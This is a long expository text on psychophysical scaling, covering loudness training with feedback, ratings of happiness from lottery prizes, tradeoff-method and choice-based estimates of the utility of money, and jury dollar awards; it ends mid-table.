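P is the sound pressure of a 1000-hertz tone and R is the number the listener should give. R roughly doubles with every 10 decibels, so a tone of 80 decibels should get about 25, one of 90 about 50 and one of 100 about 100. The exponent relating R to P comes from Stevens's standard scale of loudness.

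*Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* describes a computerised version of the training. Listeners press a button to hear a tone, choose a number with a slider, and then see the correct number. For example, a listener who chooses 25.6 might see that the correct number was 17.8. After a run of these trials, every second trial presents something new, such as a low hum or a light, which listeners rate on the learned scale without feedback. The trials in between repeat the training tones with feedback, as reminders of the scale.

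In *Computer Augmented Psychophysical Scaling*, West, Boring and Moore (2002) explain that people drift off the scale when the feedback stops. They think ordinary ratings vary so much because people make arbitrary decisions early in the task and then struggle to remember their scale. In *Cognition and Psychological Scaling*, Boring (2004) gave people half as many reminders. Their average exponents didn't change significantly, but the differences between people grew.

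A rating of 10 for a light should now mean that the light seems about as strong as the tone the listener has learned to call 10. Suppose felt loudness grows as P^p and felt brightness as S^q, where S is the intensity of the light. As in other matches between senses, the light then seems as strong as a tone of pressure P = S^(q/p), leaving out constants. Training has taught the listener to answer P^0.60, so the rating of the light is

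R = S^(0.60 × q/p)

The ratings no longer depend on the listener's old habits with numbers, but they still depend on p, which describes the listener's hearing. If brightness grows with an exponent of 0.3 for two people, but p is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, their ratings of lights will have exponents of 0.30 and 0.45. They will seem to see differently when only their hearing differs. The reminder trials wouldn't reveal this, because both people can learn to give every tone its correct number. The method therefore requires people to hear the training tones alike, and West's 1996 thesis, also called *Constrained scaling*, explicitly assumes that healthy people do.

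### How far the spread shrank

To compare spreads, West, Ward and Khosla divided the standard deviation of people's exponents by their mean. In 14 earlier studies that used magnitude estimation or cross-modality matching, this ratio averaged 0.333, which means a standard deviation of 0.20 around a mean exponent of 0.60. For their own trained listeners, West, Boring and Moore give ratios of 0.045, 0.066 and 0.152. The largest comes from ratings of lights, and Boring reports that West, Ward and Khosla left out one person with extreme results.

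The 2015 comparison tested whether training also makes results agree across laboratories. It covered nine experiments, two from 2000 and seven new ones, at three Canadian universities and one in Tokyo. The table shows how much the average exponents differed between experiments.

| Tones | Feedback | Number of experiments | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Highest ÷ lowest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
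| 1000 Hz, ordinary magnitude estimation | No | 39 | 0.22 | 3.10 |
| 1000 Hz, after training | Yes | 9 | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| 500 Hz, after training | No | 7 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| 5000 Hz, after training | No | 6 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 65 Hz, after training | No | 5 | 0.12 | 1.38 |

The agreement at 1000 hertz isn't surprising, since the listeners saw the correct number after every tone, so the other frequencies are a better test. Even there, some of the agreement may come from the shared software and similar range of tones, whereas the 39 ordinary experiments took place over decades and differed in many ways. None of the seven new groups rated the same tones without training, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

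The results at 65 hertz are weaker than they look in the table. The exponent averaged 0.92 in the new experiments, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 in the earlier ones. The new listeners had only 17 trials with the hum, which was hard to hear at low levels, and many of them rated the faintest hums at or near zero, which steepens the fitted line. The researchers also dropped runs in which the ratings followed the sound level too loosely. In the short version of the procedure, this removed 19 percent of the runs with untrained tones and probably made the remaining averages look more consistent.

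*Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* aims for a conventional loudness scale that every laboratory can reproduce, much as thermometers can agree on degrees Celsius. It doesn't present 0.60 as the true exponent for loudness. A shared scale makes ratings comparable but leaves open how sensation grows with the stimulus.

### How happy would a prize make you?

People probably hear a 1000-hertz tone in much the same way, but they may well differ in how much they would enjoy winning money. In 1998 West and Ward asked listeners trained on a loudness scale to use the same scale to rate how happy they would be to win lottery prizes from $50 to $1,000,000. Training them on prizes instead would have made little sense, because there is no correct number for the happiness that $1,000 brings, and teaching them one would have taught them an opinion along with the scale. The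 same problem would arise if raters were trained on a chatbot's answers.

The listeners stayed close to the trained scale when they rated tones. Their exponents ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 for loudness (mean 0.57) and from 0.06 to 0.39 for happiness (mean 0.24).

For a person with exponent b, doubling the happiness rating takes k times the money, where

k = 2^(1/b)

For the person with an exponent of 0.39, k is 2^2.56, or about 6, so they would need a prize of about $300 to be twice as happy as with $50. For the person with an exponent of 0.06, k is 2^16.7, or about 100,000, so they would need about $5 million.

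The second figure is an extrapolation, because the largest prize was only 20,000 times the smallest. On the fitted curve, this person's rating for a million dollars was about 1.8 times their rating for $50, compared with about 48 times for the person at the other extreme. We also can't tell from the low exponent how happy this person expected to be. Ratings that rise from 5 to 9 have the same exponent as ratings that rise from 50 to 90, so the person may have been nearly indifferent to every prize or delighted by all of them.

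West and Ward took the differences in happiness to be real. If training gives everyone the same scale, and the loudness ratings confirm that they kept to it, the differences can't come from how people use numbers. Differences in hearing are also an unlikely explanation. The highest happiness exponent was 6.5 times the lowest, so p would have to vary between people by the same factor. Variation that large should also have made the trained listeners' ratings of lights vary widely, but those ratings were fairly uniform.

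But the loudness ratings can only confirm that people used the learned scale for *tones*. Listeners got reminders when they strayed from the scale on a tone, but no correction when they judged money. A listener could therefore follow the formula for every tone and go back to their own way of using numbers for every prize. West, Boring and Moore state that the method assumes the response function doesn't depend on what people are judging. Whether the lottery results show differences in value depends heavily on that assumption.

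### Does the learned scale carry over?

Training could fail if people don't apply the learned scale to new things, or if they copy the trained exponent even where a different one would fit their experience better.

In early experiments, people trained to rate tones with an exponent of 0.60 still rated lights with an exponent near 0.3, the usual value for brightness. They also had higher exponents for a 65-hertz hum than for the training tones, as untrained listeners do. The exponent for the training tones was about 0.7 times the exponent for the hum, and the ratio was still 0.69 when West, Ward and Khosla trained people with an exponent of 0.30 instead. The ratio should stay the same if people apply whatever scale they have learned to both sounds.

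The pattern did not hold when the training exponent was 0.90. Despite the feedback, listeners reached only 0.75 for the training tones. Their exponent for the hum should have been about 1.07 to preserve the ratio, but it was 0.82, so two sounds that normally have quite different exponents came out almost alike. Boring suggests that people can learn to use less than their full range of felt magnitudes but not more. Whatever the reason, experimenters can't train raters to use any response function they choose, and training them on too steep a scale distorts the comparison it is meant to allow.

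The best evidence that training doesn't determine raters' answers comes from people with tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. In 2009 Ward and Baumann trained 14 of them on 1000-hertz tones and then had them rate tones at the pitch of their ringing. The average exponent was 0.50 for the seven with better hearing and 1.08 for the seven with poorer hearing. Ward and Baumann interpreted the higher figure as hyperacusis, an abnormal sensitivity to sound. If people had copied the trained exponent, both groups would have stayed near 0.60.

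Results with lights have been less encouraging. When Boring trained five people on tones and had them rate the brightness of grey squares on a computer screen, their exponents averaged 0.415 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. Relative to the mean, that spread is about as large as in ordinary magnitude estimation. Boring then reversed the order and trained five other people on the squares with an exponent of 0.33. Their exponents for tones averaged 0.326, nearly identical to the trained value and far from the usual 0.60. In another group, which saw each square for only a second, the average for tones was 0.41.

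The range of the lights may explain why the first of these results differed from the one in 2000. Boring's screen was much dimmer than the earlier light source, so its squares covered a narrower range. Boring calculated that if people carried over the constant from the training formula and gave the brightest light about 100, whatever its intensity, the exponent would be 0.32 for the lights used in 2000 and 0.40 for the squares on the screen. These values are close to the observed 0.33 and 0.415. The 2000 result may therefore have matched the standard exponent for brightness only because of the lights that West, Ward and Khosla happened to use.

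### Two scales for the same prizes

Boring also tested directly whether a learned scale carries over to money. Five people trained on grey squares twice, a week apart, once with an exponent of 0.20 and once with 0.46. After each training, they rated how happy various prizes would make them. Someone who applies the learned scale to money should have a happiness exponent about twice as large after training with the 0.46 exponent, even if their feelings about money haven't changed.

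The design had worked with red squares in place of prizes. The same people's average exponent rose from 0.192 to 0.371 for the grey squares and from 0.229 to 0.436 for the red squares, a factor of about 1.9 in both cases. The results for prizes were mixed.

| Person | Trained first on | Growth in exponent for grey squares | Happiness exponent after 0.20 training | Happiness exponent after 0.46 training | Growth in happiness exponent |
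|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.2 times | 0.289 | 0.299 | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 0.46 | 2.0 times | 0.265 | 0.514 | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.3 times | 0.246 | 0.235 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.1 times | 0.088 | 0.184 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.9 times | 0.089 | 0.112 | 1.3 times |

Persons 2 and 4 behaved as the theory predicts. The other three learned the new scale for the squares but rated the prizes much as they had the week before. Boring concluded that they ignored the second training and kept using the first scale. They may just as well have ignored both trainings and rated money in their own way throughout. Or they may have roughly remembered their ratings of $1,000 or $1,000,000, which seem easier to remember than the rating of a shade of red. A third session without training, and different prizes each week, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

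Persons 2 and 4 were also the only ones who started with the steeper scale, so the order of training matches the split exactly. With five people, that could be chance. Still, the experiment shows that people can stay calibrated on the training stimuli without carrying the scale over to money. West and Ward's loudness ratings couldn't rule out that possibility.

Their happiness results were not necessarily all due to habit. Persons 4 and 5 had the lowest happiness exponents under both scales, so something about them stayed the same over the week. It could have been how they value money, how they use numbers for money, or their memory of their earlier answers.

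Boring took the spread of the happiness exponents as another sign of real differences between people. Relative to the mean, the spread was 0.51 and 0.57 after the two trainings, compared with 0.35 among six other people who had no training. On this view, a calibrated scale should reduce the spread where people's experiences are alike and increase it where they differ. That may be right, but unless we know beforehand how much people differ, either a smaller or a larger spread could count as success. The spread would also grow if some people applied the steeper scale and others didn't, as seems to have happened here. Person 2, one of the two people who carried the scale over, has the highest exponent in the table, 0.514.

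Ratings of web pages raise the same doubt. Boring had eight trained people rate the visual appeal of 100 pages, each shown for half a second, and compared their ratings with those of 22 untrained people, who had rated the same pages by marking a line. Visual appeal has no physical scale, so Boring got exponents by plotting each person's ratings against the untrained group's average. The spread of these exponents, relative to their mean, was 0.70 for trained raters and 0.42 for untrained ones. Boring again inferred that training had revealed real differences in taste. Yet the trained raters' scores correlated slightly more with one another, at 0.39 compared with 0.31. They seem to have agreed a little more about which pages looked good while differing more in how widely they spread their numbers, which is the habit that training should have removed.

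### References that need no training

In magnitude matching, which Joseph Stevens and Lawrence Marks introduced in 1980, people also rate two kinds of stimuli in alternation on one scale, but without feedback. Researchers then use the ratings of one kind to adjust the ratings of the other. Suppose one person rates a tone 10 and a syrup 30, and another rates the same tone 20 and the same syrup 30. If the tone sounds equally loud to both, researchers can halve all of the second person's numbers so that the tone ratings match. This lowers the second person's syrup rating to 15, which means the syrup tastes twice as sweet to the first person.

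If people rate several tones and several syrups, researchers can adjust exponents too. Dividing a person's exponent for sweetness by their exponent for loudness cancels the response function, as in the handgrip predictions, and leaves the ratio of the two sensation exponents. Constrained scaling estimates the same ratio, and its feedback keeps the numbers for the tones from drifting during the session. Both methods assume that people hear the tones alike and that each person uses numbers the same way for tones and syrups.

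The extra stability may help to detect small differences. West, Boring and Moore used magnitude matching in a pilot study of how smooth video clips looked at different frame rates, and found that the speed of the action had no effect. After training ten people on a third clip, they found a small but significant difference in exponents between a slow and a fast clip. The spread relative to the mean was 0.19 for one clip and 0.15 for the other. Four of the ten people had clearly curved graphs that a power function doesn't describe. All the clips used the same five frame rates, so people may have recognised a frame rate from training and repeated its number. In a separate experiment with squares, Boring found that training on only five levels made people's ratings of new colours more variable. Adding random noise to the feedback, so that nobody could memorise five fixed answers, largely removed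 the problem.

The taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk dealt with differences between people by changing the top of the scale. On her general labelled magnitude scale, people mark a point on a line labelled with unevenly spaced words such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong". The top stands for the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, not just taste.

Suppose a bitter drink has a felt strength of 80 for one person and 40 for another, and the strongest tastes they can imagine have strengths of 100 and 50. On a scale that ends at the strongest imaginable taste, both people rate the drink at 80 percent, so the difference disappears. Now suppose the scale ends at the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, which for both people is a pain with a strength of 200. They rate the drink at 40 and 20 percent, and the first person's rating is twice the second's, matching the difference in what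 they taste.

Raters need no training to use the scale, but it depends on an assumption about what they imagine instead of the one about tones. Someone who has had a kidney stone may imagine a stronger pain than someone who hasn't, and would then mark every taste lower. The positions of the words also come from earlier magnitude estimates, so they are subject to the same uncertainty about how people use numbers. For taste, it is plausible that the worst pain someone can imagine has little to do with how bitter a drink seems to them. A happiness scale that ended at the greatest happiness imaginable would be harder to defend. People who get more happiness out of everything would probably also imagine a higher top, so the scale would hide the difference it was meant to measure.

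## The utility of money from ratings, matches and choices

Economists use *utility* to mean how good something is to a person, and a utility function U(x) gives the utility of each amount of money x. Money is a useful test case for graded ratings because its amounts are exact, like the intensities of tones, but its worth to someone is a matter of preference. Researchers can also compare what people say about money with what they choose.

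Many researchers assume that utility is a power function:

U(x) = x^r

Each extra dollar adds the same utility if r is 1, and less than the one before if r is below 1. With r = 0.43, doubling a sum multiplies its utility by 2^0.43 (about 1.35), and doubling the utility requires multiplying the sum by 2^(1/0.43) (about 5). Someone with this function who won $1,000 would have needed to win about $5,000 to be twice as happy.

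Most economists would object to the phrase "twice as happy". Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, trace the objection to the early 20th century, when economists decided that utility should explain only what people choose. Ordinal utility is enough to explain purchases and prices. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a cardinal function from choices between gambles, but most economists accepted it only for gambles and not as a measure of how good money is. If ratings and risky choices led to the same curve, that would count against this distinction.

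### Happiness, loudness and bitter drinks

Galanter (1974) describes an experiment from 1962 in which people judged how happy various sums of money would make them. The happiness they predicted grew as a power function of the sum, with an exponent of about 0.43. Getting people to make similar judgments about losing money was extremely difficult.

In *Cross-Modality Matching of Money Against Other Continua* (Galanter and Pliner, 1974), people matched imaginary gains to the loudness of sounds, and the exponent for gains was within a few percent of the earlier one. The exponent for losses was 0.59, so a loss has to be about 3.2 times as large to be twice as bad. As a check, people also matched losses to the unpleasantness of drinking bitter solutions of different strengths, and the exponent was 0.63. In 1990 Galanter still described the utility of money as close to a square root, an exponent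 of 0.5.

This looks like strong support from three very different tasks, but the agreement between happiness ratings and loudness matches may be close to automatic, for the same reason as the success of the handgrip predictions. If the value of a gain grows as x^r and felt loudness as the power p of sound pressure, the match has the exponent r/p. To get back to utility, the researcher multiplies this by an exponent for loudness, which is p × m if it comes from number judgments with the response exponent m:

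(r/p) × (p × m) = r × m

Happiness ratings have this exponent too, if people use numbers for happiness as they do for loudness. Both methods would give 0.43 if r were 0.43 and m were 1, or if r were 0.86 and m were 0.5. In the second case, doubling a person's happiness would take about 2.2 times the money instead of five times. The agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that 0.43 describes people's happiness. The evidence from bitter drinks has the same weakness if the exponent for bitterness also came from number judgments.

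The difference between gains and losses is less vulnerable to this problem, because if the same m multiplies both exponents, it cancels out of their ratio (0.59 for losses to 0.43 for gains). A narrower range of losses than of gains could still have raised the loss exponent, as narrow ranges usually do for tones and lights.

Galanter and Holman (1967), in *Some invariances of the isosensitivity function*, avoided ratings altogether. In a detection experiment, people decide whether a faint signal was present, and the experimenter can vary what each kind of right or wrong answer pays. Higher pay for catching a signal makes people readier to answer yes. As Galanter reports, people behaved in the same way whenever the payments stood in the same ratios. A power function predicts this, because multiplying two payments x and y by the same factor k leaves the ratio of their utilities unchanged:

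(kx)^r / (ky)^r = (x/y)^r

With logarithmic utility, the ratio would change. The logarithm of 10 is 1.43 times the logarithm of 5, but the logarithm of 200 is only 1.15 times the logarithm of 100. So the experiments favour a power function, but they can't determine its exponent because k cancels for every r. People who ignored the money would also pass the test. Galanter thought other studies had not seriously challenged the power function or the exponent, but he called all of the data "sketchy".

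### Equal steps of money

Choices between gambles need no ratings, but interpreting them requires a theory of how people treat probabilities. In expected utility theory, a gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise has the value

p × U(x) + (1 − p) × U(y)

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, a decision weight w(p) replaces the probability. For gambles with two possible gains, of which x is the larger, the value is

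w(p) × U(x) + (1 − w(p)) × U(y)

Earlier experiments put the average weight of a one-third chance at about one third, but the weight of a two-thirds chance at only about 0.51.

Ignoring probability weighting can make a straight utility function look curved. Suppose every dollar has the same utility for a person, who gives a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51. A two-thirds chance of $10,000 is then worth $5,100 to them. A researcher who assumes expected utility will conclude that $5,100 has two thirds of the utility of $10,000, which implies an r of 0.60 when the correct value is 1.

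Abdellaoui and colleagues avoided the problem by using the *tradeoff method*. They recruited 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan and dropped three who gave erratic answers. The sums were in French francs (FF, about six to the dollar), and all the gambles were hypothetical.

Each student first compared two gambles. One offered a one-third chance of FF 5,000 and otherwise FF 2,000. The other offered a one-third chance of a larger prize, t₁, but otherwise only FF 1,000. A computer varied t₁ until the gambles were equally attractive. Writing w for the weight of a one-third chance, this means that

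w × [U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1 − w) × [U(2,000) − U(1,000)]

In the next round, t₁ replaced the 5,000, and the student looked for a larger prize t₂ that made the two gambles equally attractive again. The right-hand side stays the same, so the step from t₁ to t₂ must add as much utility as the step from 5,000 to t₁. Six rounds give seven sums equally spaced in utility, whatever the value of w, as long as it doesn't change between rounds.

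In the other task, which involved no gambles, the students looked for a sum s₂ that they preferred to t₁ exactly as strongly as they preferred t₁ to FF 5,000. They continued in the same way up to s₆. If strength of preference corresponds to differences in utility, these sums are also equally spaced in utility, and each should equal its counterpart from the gambles.

| Utility, with FF 5,000 as 0 | Average sum from gambles (FF) | Average sum from strength of preference (FF) |
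|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 (shared starting step) |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the five differences was statistically significant. Both sets of steps widened as the sums grew, so each extra franc added less utility, and Abdellaoui and colleagues could reject linear utility in both cases.

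The curves were only moderately bent, though. Suppose someone took the average first step, from 5,000 to 8,048. Their last sum would be about 23,300 if every franc had the same utility (a straight line), about 36,900 with Galanter's exponent of 0.43, and about 87,000 with logarithmic utility, where each step multiplies the sum by the same factor. The average from the gambles, 26,810, is nearest the straight-line figure, and the average from strength of preference, 30,161, is about halfway between that figure and Galanter's. Two methods can agree more easily when both give gentle curves than when both give strongly bent ones.

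### Checking that a difference would show

The lack of a difference is weak evidence unless the experiment could have detected one, so Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked 34 of the students to name sure amounts that were as good as a gamble between FF 5,000 and their own t₆. The chance of winning the larger prize was one third in one version and two thirds in another. The table gives the exponents that the researchers fitted to each student's answers. When the exponent r is negative, the utility function is −x^r, which still rises with x but levels off towards a ceiling.

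| Method | Students | Median exponent | Mean exponent | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoffs between gambles | 47 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Strength of preference | 47 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Sure amounts, one-third chance | 34 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Sure amounts, two-thirds chance, expected utility | 34 | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.97 |
| Sure amounts, two-thirds chance, prospect theory | 34 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.01 |

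Under expected utility, the results from the two-thirds gambles clearly differed from all the others (p = 0.001). When the researchers gave the two-thirds probability a weight of 0.51, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.6). They took this weight from earlier studies and used it for every student, rather than adjusting it to make these results agree.

The check shows that the experiment could detect a difference of about one in the exponent, which is very large, roughly the gap between a straight line and a logarithm. It could have missed smaller differences because the exponents from strength of preference varied so much. The 95 percent interval for their mean runs from about 0.5 to 1.7. The sums may also differ between tasks. All five were higher in the strength-of-preference task, by about 12 percent for the largest, but with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211, the data are compatible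 both with no gap and with a gap more than twice the one observed. Abdellaoui and colleagues suspect that the first two sums served as anchors and made the first step seem larger than it was. Since each answer builds on the one before, an early error would also carry through to all the later sums.

### A common value or a common strategy?

The agreement is more informative than the one between happiness ratings and loudness, because it didn't follow from the algebra. The students never put a number on the strength of a preference. They only judged whether two preferences were equally strong, which people can do correctly even if they report strong preferences in exaggerated or cautious numbers. The response exponent m therefore doesn't affect the result. But m might explain why Galanter's figure is lower. If the exponent for value is 0.64 and people report happiness with an m of 0.67, their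 ratings will have an exponent of 0.43. The people, sums and instructions also differed between the studies, however.

In both tasks, students still saw one sum and looked for a higher one, five or six times in a row. A student could have added about FF 3,000 each time, or a little more as the numbers grew, without considering what the money was worth. This rule would produce nearly the same curve in both tasks.

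Abdellaoui and colleagues raise this objection themselves, but they also give a more favourable reason to expect agreement. In the gambles, the advantage of t₁ over 5,000 has to outweigh the loss of FF 1,000 in the other outcome, and in the next round the advantage of t₂ over t₁ has to outweigh the same loss. A student who weighs these advantages is already judging strength of preference. If people make risky choices that way, the tasks agree because people use the same values in both.

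The sure amounts help to decide between these explanations. In that task the student looks for a sum between two others, so adding a regular amount isn't an obvious strategy, yet the results still agreed. Something more than a habit of spacing numbers therefore probably connects the tasks. The evidence would be more convincing if the comparison didn't also depend on an average probability weight.

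These results concern averages, and the students differed greatly. The standard deviation of t₆ was FF 14,777, more than half its mean. If these differences came from how much each student valued money, students whose utility flattened early in the gambles should also have shown early flattening in their strength-of-preference judgments. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant results when they analyzed individuals, and did not report those analyses. They considered the data too noisy and thought that testing individuals would take a much larger sample. The experiment therefore supports a common curve for the group, but leaves open whether an individual's judgments are related to that individual's choices.

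### Changing the curve by changing the amounts on offer

Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, doubt that people have a stable utility function. In their theory, *decision by sampling*, people compare a sum of money with other sums that come to mind, and its value is the fraction of those sums that it exceeds. If the other sums are $2, $5, $8 and $15, then $10 is larger than three of the four, so its value is 0.75. If they are $2, $15, $19 and $25, it is larger than only one, so its value is 0.25. This value is the sum's relative rank, which is also one of the two ingredients in Parducci's range-frequency formula.

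The theory accounts for the usual concave shape of utility functions without assuming that people care less about each extra pound. Most payments into bank accounts are small, so a rise from £100 to £200 passes many more of the sums a person remembers than a rise from £900 to £1,000 does.

To test the theory, Stewart and colleagues gave two groups of students 150 choices such as a 60 percent chance of £200 or £10 for certain. Both groups had the same probabilities and the same lowest and highest prizes, but different prizes in between:

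- mostly small: £10, £20, £50, £100, £200, £500
- mostly large: £10, £310, £410, £460, £490, £500

The fitted utility function rose steeply and then flattened in the first group, but rose slowly at first and then steeply in the second. £200 had a higher fitted utility in the first group than £310 had in the second. In two further experiments, which used evenly spaced prizes for the second group, the curve also changed in the expected direction. The researchers estimated that the prizes affected the curves about as much as differences between people did. They concluded that the shape of a utility function comes at least partly from the set of questions rather than from the person.

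Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019) tested this on a much larger scale in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*. The seven researchers, who included Stewart, came from psychology and economics, and some had a bigger stake in the theory than others. They combined 14 new experiments with five of the original ones, with 1,880 people in total. Seven of the eight close replications reproduced the effect. Across all 19 experiments, the two fitted curves differed by 0.17 at a comparable point, on a scale where the highest prize or probability has a value of about 1.

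But the effect also appeared where, according to the theory, it should not have. In four experiments, each person answered questions from both sets in one mixed series, with no sign of which set a question came from. These people had only one collection of prizes to compare with, so they should have had one curve. When the researchers later split the answers by set and fitted a curve to each, the curves differed by 0.13, compared with 0.19 for separate groups.

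They then looked at the choices themselves, without fitting a curve. Some pairs of gambles occurred in both conditions, such as a 20 percent chance of £500 against an 80 percent chance of £100. £100 ranked fairly high when most prizes were small, but was the lowest of the evenly spaced prizes. If rank determines value, more people should take the safer £100 gamble when most prizes are small. But across 20 such pairs, the odds of a safe choice were about 10 percent lower in that condition, with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 17 percent.

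Simulations suggested how the same underlying values could produce different curves. Alempaki and colleagues created 200 artificial decision-makers with the utility function x^0.9 and gave them the same questions. When random errors were equally large in every choice, the fitting procedure recovered the function well from either set. When errors were larger for prizes that were further apart, it produced two different curves, much like those from real people. The procedure assumes that how reliably someone picks the better gamble depends on the ratio of the two expected utilities. When that assumption is wrong, the procedure distorts the utility function to fit the choices, and the distortion depends on which prizes were in the set. Adding a tendency to play safe when both prizes were high had a similar effect.

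This considerably weakens the case against stable values but doesn't remove it. Stewart and colleagues also cite changes in people's choices that are visible without curve fitting. In a 2009 experiment, people's preference between a 40 percent chance of 75 points and a 30 percent chance of 100 points depended on the amounts and probabilities in the choices just before. In another experiment, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between two small lotteries, and their choices varied with the prices they had just paid. The surroundings can evidently affect some choices, but the large shifts in the fitted curves are poor evidence of the size of the effect.

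The re-examination also gives reason for caution about using the curves as measurements, because two people with identical preferences could receive different utility functions if they answered different questions. The effect of range was visible in people's responses to tones, but with gambles much of it may come from the statistical model that turns choices into utilities.

### Risk aversion from imprecise numbers

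A curved utility function may also reflect how people perceive numbers. In *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017) propose that people represent sums of money imprecisely, as they do the loudness of a tone, and make the best decisions they can with these impressions. They will then seem to dislike risk even if they only want as much money as possible.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a sum x leaves an impression equal to log x plus random noise. An unusually high impression is probably high partly by chance, so a sensible person moves their estimate back towards the sums they usually meet:

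estimate of log x = usual value + β × (impression − usual value)

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ² is the variance of log x among the sums the person expects, and ν² is the variance of the noise. Estimates of x typically grow as x^β, more slowly than x itself, because β is below 1. The person will usually prefer a chance p of winning x to a sure amount c if p × x^β is greater than c^β. An observer would fit a power utility function with exponent β, although every dollar is worth the same to this person.

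In an experiment that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951, people could pay five cents for an even chance of winning a larger sum. The bet is fair if the prize is ten cents, but one participant accepted half the time only when it was about 10.5 cents. A β of 0.93 would account for that. This participant's acceptance rate also rose gradually as the prize grew, much as people become more likely to call one weight heavier than another as the difference increases. Expected utility theory on its own predicts a sudden switch from always refusing to always accepting, whereas noisy impressions explain both the gradual rise and the caution.

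Khaw and colleagues use the same bet to show why a curved utility of wealth is an unlikely cause. Their argument, which comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, assumes that at every level of wealth, a person would refuse to risk 5 cents for an even chance of gaining 5.5. Such a person must value an extra cent about 9 percent less for every 10.5 cents added to their wealth, so with $5 more, an extra cent would be worth only about 1 percent as much to them. They would have to turn down an even chance of unlimited wealth if the alternative was losing 84 cents.

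If the theory is right, people with noisier impressions of numbers should choose more erratically and also seem more cautious. A person's exponent could then be stable and specific to that person, and even predict how they gamble, without measuring how much they value money.

It also offers another explanation for the agreement that Abdellaoui and colleagues found. Their students read every sum as a number, whether they were comparing gambles or judging strength of preference. If 25,000 doesn't seem five times as large as 5,000, the curve will bend in every task, so agreement between the tasks doesn't show whether the bend comes from the value of money or from how large the numbers seem. However, Khaw and colleagues intend their theory for small gambles, not for sums that would noticeably change how someone lives. FF 25,000 was about $4,000, which would have mattered to most students.

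### Is utility a power function?

The exponents so far describe people's values only if utility is roughly a power function. *An Empirical Assessment of the Form of Utility Functions* (Kirby, 2011) tested this assumption in seven experiments with real money. Students and other adults considered pairs of gambles. Some stated how large one prize would have to be to make the two gambles equally good, and for others Kirby estimated that amount from a series of choices.

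The form of a utility function limits how the equalising amount can change when the other prizes do. If utility is a power function, tripling all the other prizes should triple the equalising amount, because (3x)^r = 3^r × x^r, so the utility of both gambles grows by the same factor. The equalising amounts, plotted against the other prizes, would then lie on a straight line through zero for any value of r. Kirby chose the prizes so that each of the usual functions predicted a straight line with a particular slope or intercept.

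Across the seven experiments, the results departed systematically from the predictions of power functions, logarithms and negative exponentials. Kirby concluded that the most widely assumed forms of utility are incorrect.

A power function can still be a fair approximation over a limited range, but its exponent depends on the range. Someone who owns $1,000 might value money by the logarithm of their total wealth, so that the utility of gaining x dollars is log((1,000 + x)/1,000). A researcher who doesn't know that this person's utility is logarithmic might fit a power function to the person's perfectly accurate judgments of the utility of two gains.

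| Gains compared | Utility of the larger gain ÷ utility of the smaller | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 and $1,000 | 7.3 | 0.86 |
| $1,000 and $10,000 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| $10,000 and $100,000 | 1.9 | 0.28 |

The person has the same values in every row and no odd habits with numbers. The exponent falls by two thirds because a power function is the wrong curve for those values. This may partly explain why the trained listeners who rated lottery prizes of up to a million dollars had a mean exponent of 0.24, compared with Galanter's 0.43.

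Fitting the wrong form can also create misleading differences between people. Someone who owns $100,000 and follows the same logarithmic rule would have an exponent of 0.98 for gains of $1,000 and $10,000, instead of 0.54. The two people's exponents would probably still differ a year later, and they would differ with either ratings or choices. The difference would be real, but it would come from their wealth. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask how much money they have or test both people over a much wider range of sums.

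## Money amounts given as answers

In the experiments on utility, people judged amounts of money, but jurors and survey respondents often use money as the scale. They say how much a company should pay for hurting someone, or what they would give to save a species. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, classify such answers as magnitude estimation without a modulus. Dollars have a meaningful zero and no upper limit, but nobody tells respondents that some standard case is worth, say, $100,000, so each person has to choose a starting point.

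Two jurors might agree on everything except that starting point:

| Case | Juror A's award | Juror B's award | Award ÷ award in the mild case, for either juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $20,000 | $2 million | 1 |
| Serious | $50,000 | $5 million | 2.5 |
| Grave | $200,000 | $20 million | 10 |

This hundredfold difference would not change the exponent in a loudness experiment, but it matters a great deal in court because the defendant has to pay the actual amount.

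### Agreement on outrage, scatter in dollars

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied how people set them. They wrote 28 short accounts of cases in which a firm's product had injured someone and the firm already owed compensation. Each of 899 adults eligible for jury service read ten cases and answered the same question about every one. Some rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was on a 7-point scale, others rated how severely to punish the firm on a similar scale, and the rest named an amount in dollars.

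On average, the three groups ranked the cases in much the same order. The median dollar awards had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the average punishment ratings and 0.80 with the average outrage ratings. Individual answers agreed much less, especially in dollars. Kahneman and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the answers came from differences between the cases:

| Question | Share of variance due to the cases | Share after converting each person's answers to ranks |
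|---|---|---|
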